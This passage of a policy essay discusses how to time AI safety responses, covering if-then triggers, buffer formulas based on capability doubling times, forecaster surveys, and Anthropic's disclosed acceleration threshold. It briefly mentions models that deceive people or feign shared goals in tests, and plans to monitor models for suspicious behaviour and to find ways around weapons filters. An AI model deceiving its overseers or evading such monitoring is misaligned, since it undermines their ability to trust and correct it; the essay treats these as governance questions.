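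Testing whether a model has reached the trigger is harder than defining it. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without. Testers mostly use much easier tasks, such as biology questions, and argue that a model that fails them is far from the trigger. Once models pass these tasks, the tasks stop being useful, because passing shows only that a model might be dangerous.

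People also have to agree on what should happen after the trigger, and a measurement may not settle that. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups were asked to imagine that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their medians became 20.5% and 18%, so an agreed measurement would have removed most of the disagreement.

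The superforecasters and experts still disagreed about the consequences. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, a median chance below 0.5%, while the experts gave each more than 18%. Assuming that progress had become three or even ten times as fast did not close this gap. The survey was tiny, but it points to a weakness of if-then rules. Two officials could agree that a model had passed the trigger and still disagree about whether that justified an expensive response.

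Preparing for many kinds of trouble at once is another way to act without forecasting dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will, so they want to reform institutions and help society withstand harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the use of AI lags far behind its invention where safety matters.

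Present measurements can tell us where to start. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue for a resilience program because American critical infrastructure is already becoming dependent on AI faster than its operators can protect against the risks. That argument would hold even if AI never improved again. Backup systems that work without AI are useful whether a failure comes from a bad update this year or from a superhuman hacker in 2035.

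The broader case for resilience relies on forecasts, though not on predicted dates. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If governments could keep most people from getting dangerous models, they would have less reason to spend on resilience.

The case for relying on present measurements also depends on how quickly harm could spread. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but a criminal can use a new hacking model on the day it appears, and a company can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of faster AI research seriously, and plan to test AI regularly on long, open-ended research projects to get early warning if it becomes able to automate AI research.

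### Why waiting for evidence can mean acting too late

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. His example was an early twentieth-century British commission that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

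A nowcaster in 1905 could have measured road dust perfectly and still failed to anticipate traffic deaths, suburbs and air pollution. Better forecasting might not have helped either. Collingridge doubted that anyone could foresee such effects reliably and recommended making decisions that people could correct later. This supports planning from present measurements, but only where people can still change course. It offers little protection if the first clear evidence of harm is an epidemic.

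In the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected plenty of evidence that such AI was close, but no signal that would make it socially acceptable to act on that evidence, as a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave a building. He cited a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. He also argued that even the people building a technology may not know how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

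In an if-then commitment, people agree in advance what will count as a reason to act. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers some evidence that such commitments are hard to make work. It describes triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that seems to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. Models have now met or nearly met these conditions, but AI companies have not paused development as such a commitment would have required.

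However, nobody made those commitments in 2020, and it is easy to choose triggers afterwards that would have gone off. People have also learned since then that a model can deceive someone in a test without causing a disaster, so some of those triggers may have been set too low. Still, a company can always find a similar reason to change its own trigger as it gets close, especially if a pause would cost it billions. Putting the trigger in writing makes the change visible but doesn't prevent it.

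The third argument, from Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, is that AI's present abilities are a poor guide to its future ones. In this March 2025 essay, Ege Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or making images, all of which people considered central by 2025.

Erdil's main example of the mistake is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. The calculation starts from research suggesting that language models could help with tasks that make up 20% of American wages. It then assumes that automation would pay for 23% of those tasks:

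0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks

Savings on those tasks add up to a total gain of less than 1%. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for AI somewhat better than what existed at the time, but it leaves out everything AI might become able to do in the following decade.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. The warning is about forecasts of more than a few years, so it applies much less to someone who measures AI's hacking ability today to decide on defenses for next spring.

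The alternative that Erdil proposes, reasoning from how hard tasks are in principle, is also very uncertain. Erdil suggests that the total computing power needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's could be anywhere from what people have already used to about 10^45 operations. If people have used 10^30 so far, that leaves 15 factors of ten. Growth of a thousandfold by 2030 would cover three of them:

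3 ÷ 15 = 20%

Halving this 20% to allow for mistakes in the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true chance is higher, because developers could make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. But the 20% comes mainly from treating every factor of ten as equally likely, which is what one assumes without better information. That is enough reason to pay attention to the possibility, but not enough to plan a budget.

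### Where to set a trigger

A trigger has to go off early enough for people to respond. Karnofsky suggests leaving a "buffer" by acting when tests show that a dangerous capability is near. The size of the buffer depends on the lead time, which is how long the response takes once someone has decided on it. If capability grows steadily:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^((lead time + measurement delay) ÷ doubling time)

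Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place, and measurements are three months old when officials see them. AI then improves for 15 months between passing the trigger and the safeguard being ready. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 18-fold in that time, so the trigger must be set at about 1/18 of the dangerous level. If they double every seven months, it can be set at about 1/4.4 of that level.

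If the danger begins when models can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours, the trigger is a horizon of 36 hours at the slower pace and 9 hours at the faster one. The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, so they would have just passed the 36-hour trigger. Models would have passed the 9-hour trigger early that year, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

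If the harm would be catastrophic, it is better to overestimate the pace of progress than to underestimate it. Suppose officials assume a seven-month doubling time and the true one is 3.6 months. Models then reach the dangerous level less than eight months after passing the trigger. Officials learn that the trigger was passed three months afterward and need 12 more months to prepare the safeguard, so it arrives about seven months late, when models are at four times the dangerous level. If officials instead assume 3.6 months and the true doubling time is seven, the safeguard is ready about 14 months early, which wastes money and may hold back useful products.

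The growth rate matters most for slow responses:

| Lead time, with a 3-month measurement delay | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1/1.5 | 1/2.2 |
| 6 months | 1/2.4 | 1/5.7 |
| 12 months | 1/4.4 | 1/18 |
| 36 months | 1/48 | 1/1,800 |

Officials can misjudge the growth rate and still set the trigger about right if their response takes one month. If it takes three years, the trigger for a danger that arises at 160 hours could be anywhere from 5 minutes to 3.4 hours. Models passed both lengths long ago, so officials can't use the trigger to time their response and have to decide whether to start now.

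A trigger therefore requires officials to forecast the growth rate over the next 15 months, but not when AI will reach the dangerous level. If progress stopped for three years, a safeguard scheduled for a fixed date would take effect too early, while the trigger would not go off until progress resumed.

Even a short forecast of growth can be wrong. If AI speeds up AI research so much that the doubling time falls to 1.8 months just after models pass the trigger, capability grows more than 300-fold in the 15 months instead of 18-fold. The formula also assumes that officials know which level of capability is dangerous and can measure the current level. When a measurement is as uncertain as METR's was for Opus 4.6, a cautious official should compare the trigger with the top of the confidence interval.

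The lead time is also a forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding more ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such flaws. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 1, 2027, because this was a research problem. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, after seven and a half months instead of more than ten. Assuming a three-month delay and the faster growth rate, the planned lead time would have required a trigger at 1/13 of the dangerous level, while the actual lead time would have allowed one at 1/8. Many projects take longer than planned instead.

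Much of this problem goes away if developers can stop, because they could agree not to pass a limit until the safeguard exists, however long that takes. A slow safeguard would then delay the developer without endangering everyone else. The trigger would have to allow only for the measurement delay, so it could be set at 1/1.3 or 1/1.8 of the dangerous level instead of 1/4.4 or 1/18.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something similar in November 2026. Companies would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the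 company's loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, in part because it helps predict how strong a model will be.

Kaplan also thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a company could stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at AI research. A limit also works only if companies obey it, which is a larger problem. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that applies when a developer without such commitments is close to building a stronger model. In a close race, several companies might use that clause at once.

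### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10 while the company was preparing to sell shares, disclosed that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not base its conclusion on what it had observed from current models.

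Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing this. The other is the AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress described earlier. This counts whether the company observes the doubling or only expects it, but continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed progress up further.

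Allowing for expectations makes sense because a change of pace takes a long time to show up in test scores. Suppose progress on Anthropic's capability index suddenly doubled from 15 to 30 points a year. After three months, the best model would be less than four points above the old trend, not much more than the margin of error for a single model. That gap could also be a one-off jump, so the company would need several more models to be sure. By then it would have spent most of a year doing research at the faster pace.

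In the first version of the filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. METR had a full year of data when it estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but the public scores alone still left a wide range of possible estimates.

So the company with the best view of its own research did not think a nowcast was enough. It also needed a forecast of roughly the next few models, the same kind of short forecast that the trigger formula contains, but it did not need a date for AGI.

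But an expected doubling is much harder for outsiders to check than an observed one. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, it could at least examine the company's data, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. In November, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the redacted evidence. If a company can use private expectations to declare a threshold met, it can also use them to delay the declaration. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing a forecast, such as its expected index score in six months, that others could later compare with the result.

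It is also unclear what actions the trigger led to. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and models, and assess alignment more systematically. The plans also include the work on finding holes in its filters, which Anthropic had finished a month before the announcement because it had set a calendar deadline instead of waiting for the threshold. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

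Yudkowsky's argument holds up fairly well here. A leading AI company announced in an amendment to a share prospectus that it expected AI to double the pace of AI progress, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. But while some people carried on as usual, others were already responding. Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and its chief executive was asking for a legal speed limit.

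### Sorting decisions by lead time and reversibility

Whether a nowcast is enough depends mostly on how long a decision takes to have an effect and whether people can undo it.

| Decision | Lead time | Can people undo it? | What the decision can rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening the filters on a released model | Days or weeks | Yes | A nowcast |
| Choosing which models to test first | Weeks | Yes | A nowcast |
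| Building a new system to test safeguards | Months | Yes | A nowcast and a short forecast of growth |
| Replacing old software in hospitals and power grids | Years | Mostly | A rough chance that the danger arrives in time to matter |
| Negotiating an international agreement | Years | With difficulty | The same, plus a view of what the agreement should cover |
| Publishing a model's weights | None | No | A forecast of what people could later do with the model |

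Arguing about timelines mostly does little to help with quick, reversible decisions. If a company tightens a filter and finds that it blocks too many chemistry students, it can loosen the filter the next day. A company that reviews its filters every week needs much less foresight than one that reviews them once a year.

Decisions that take a long time to carry out require some view of the future, but the exact date matters less. Suppose it costs $1 billion to start replacing vulnerable hospital software now instead of waiting, and starting now would prevent $20 billion in damage if powerful hacking tools arrived within five years. Starting now is worthwhile on average if the chance of the tools arriving in that time is above 5%. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% and one who puts it at 60% disagree widely about AI but should make the same decision. They should decide differently only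 if starting now cost between $2 billion and $12 billion. Some preparations are useful in so many scenarios that even this calculation is unnecessary. Karnofsky gives the example of strong security for model weights, the numbers a thief would copy to steal a company's model.

Publishing a model's weights takes no time, but measuring its present abilities is still not enough to justify it. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and better training methods or software may later give the model abilities that nobody found before its release. Testing only what the model can do today therefore tends to underestimate the risk. Open models also have large benefits, and withholding one protects nobody if an equally capable model is already available. But because published weights can't be taken back, a developer who is unsure of the risk has reason to wait six months and test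 the model again with newer methods before deciding whether to publish.
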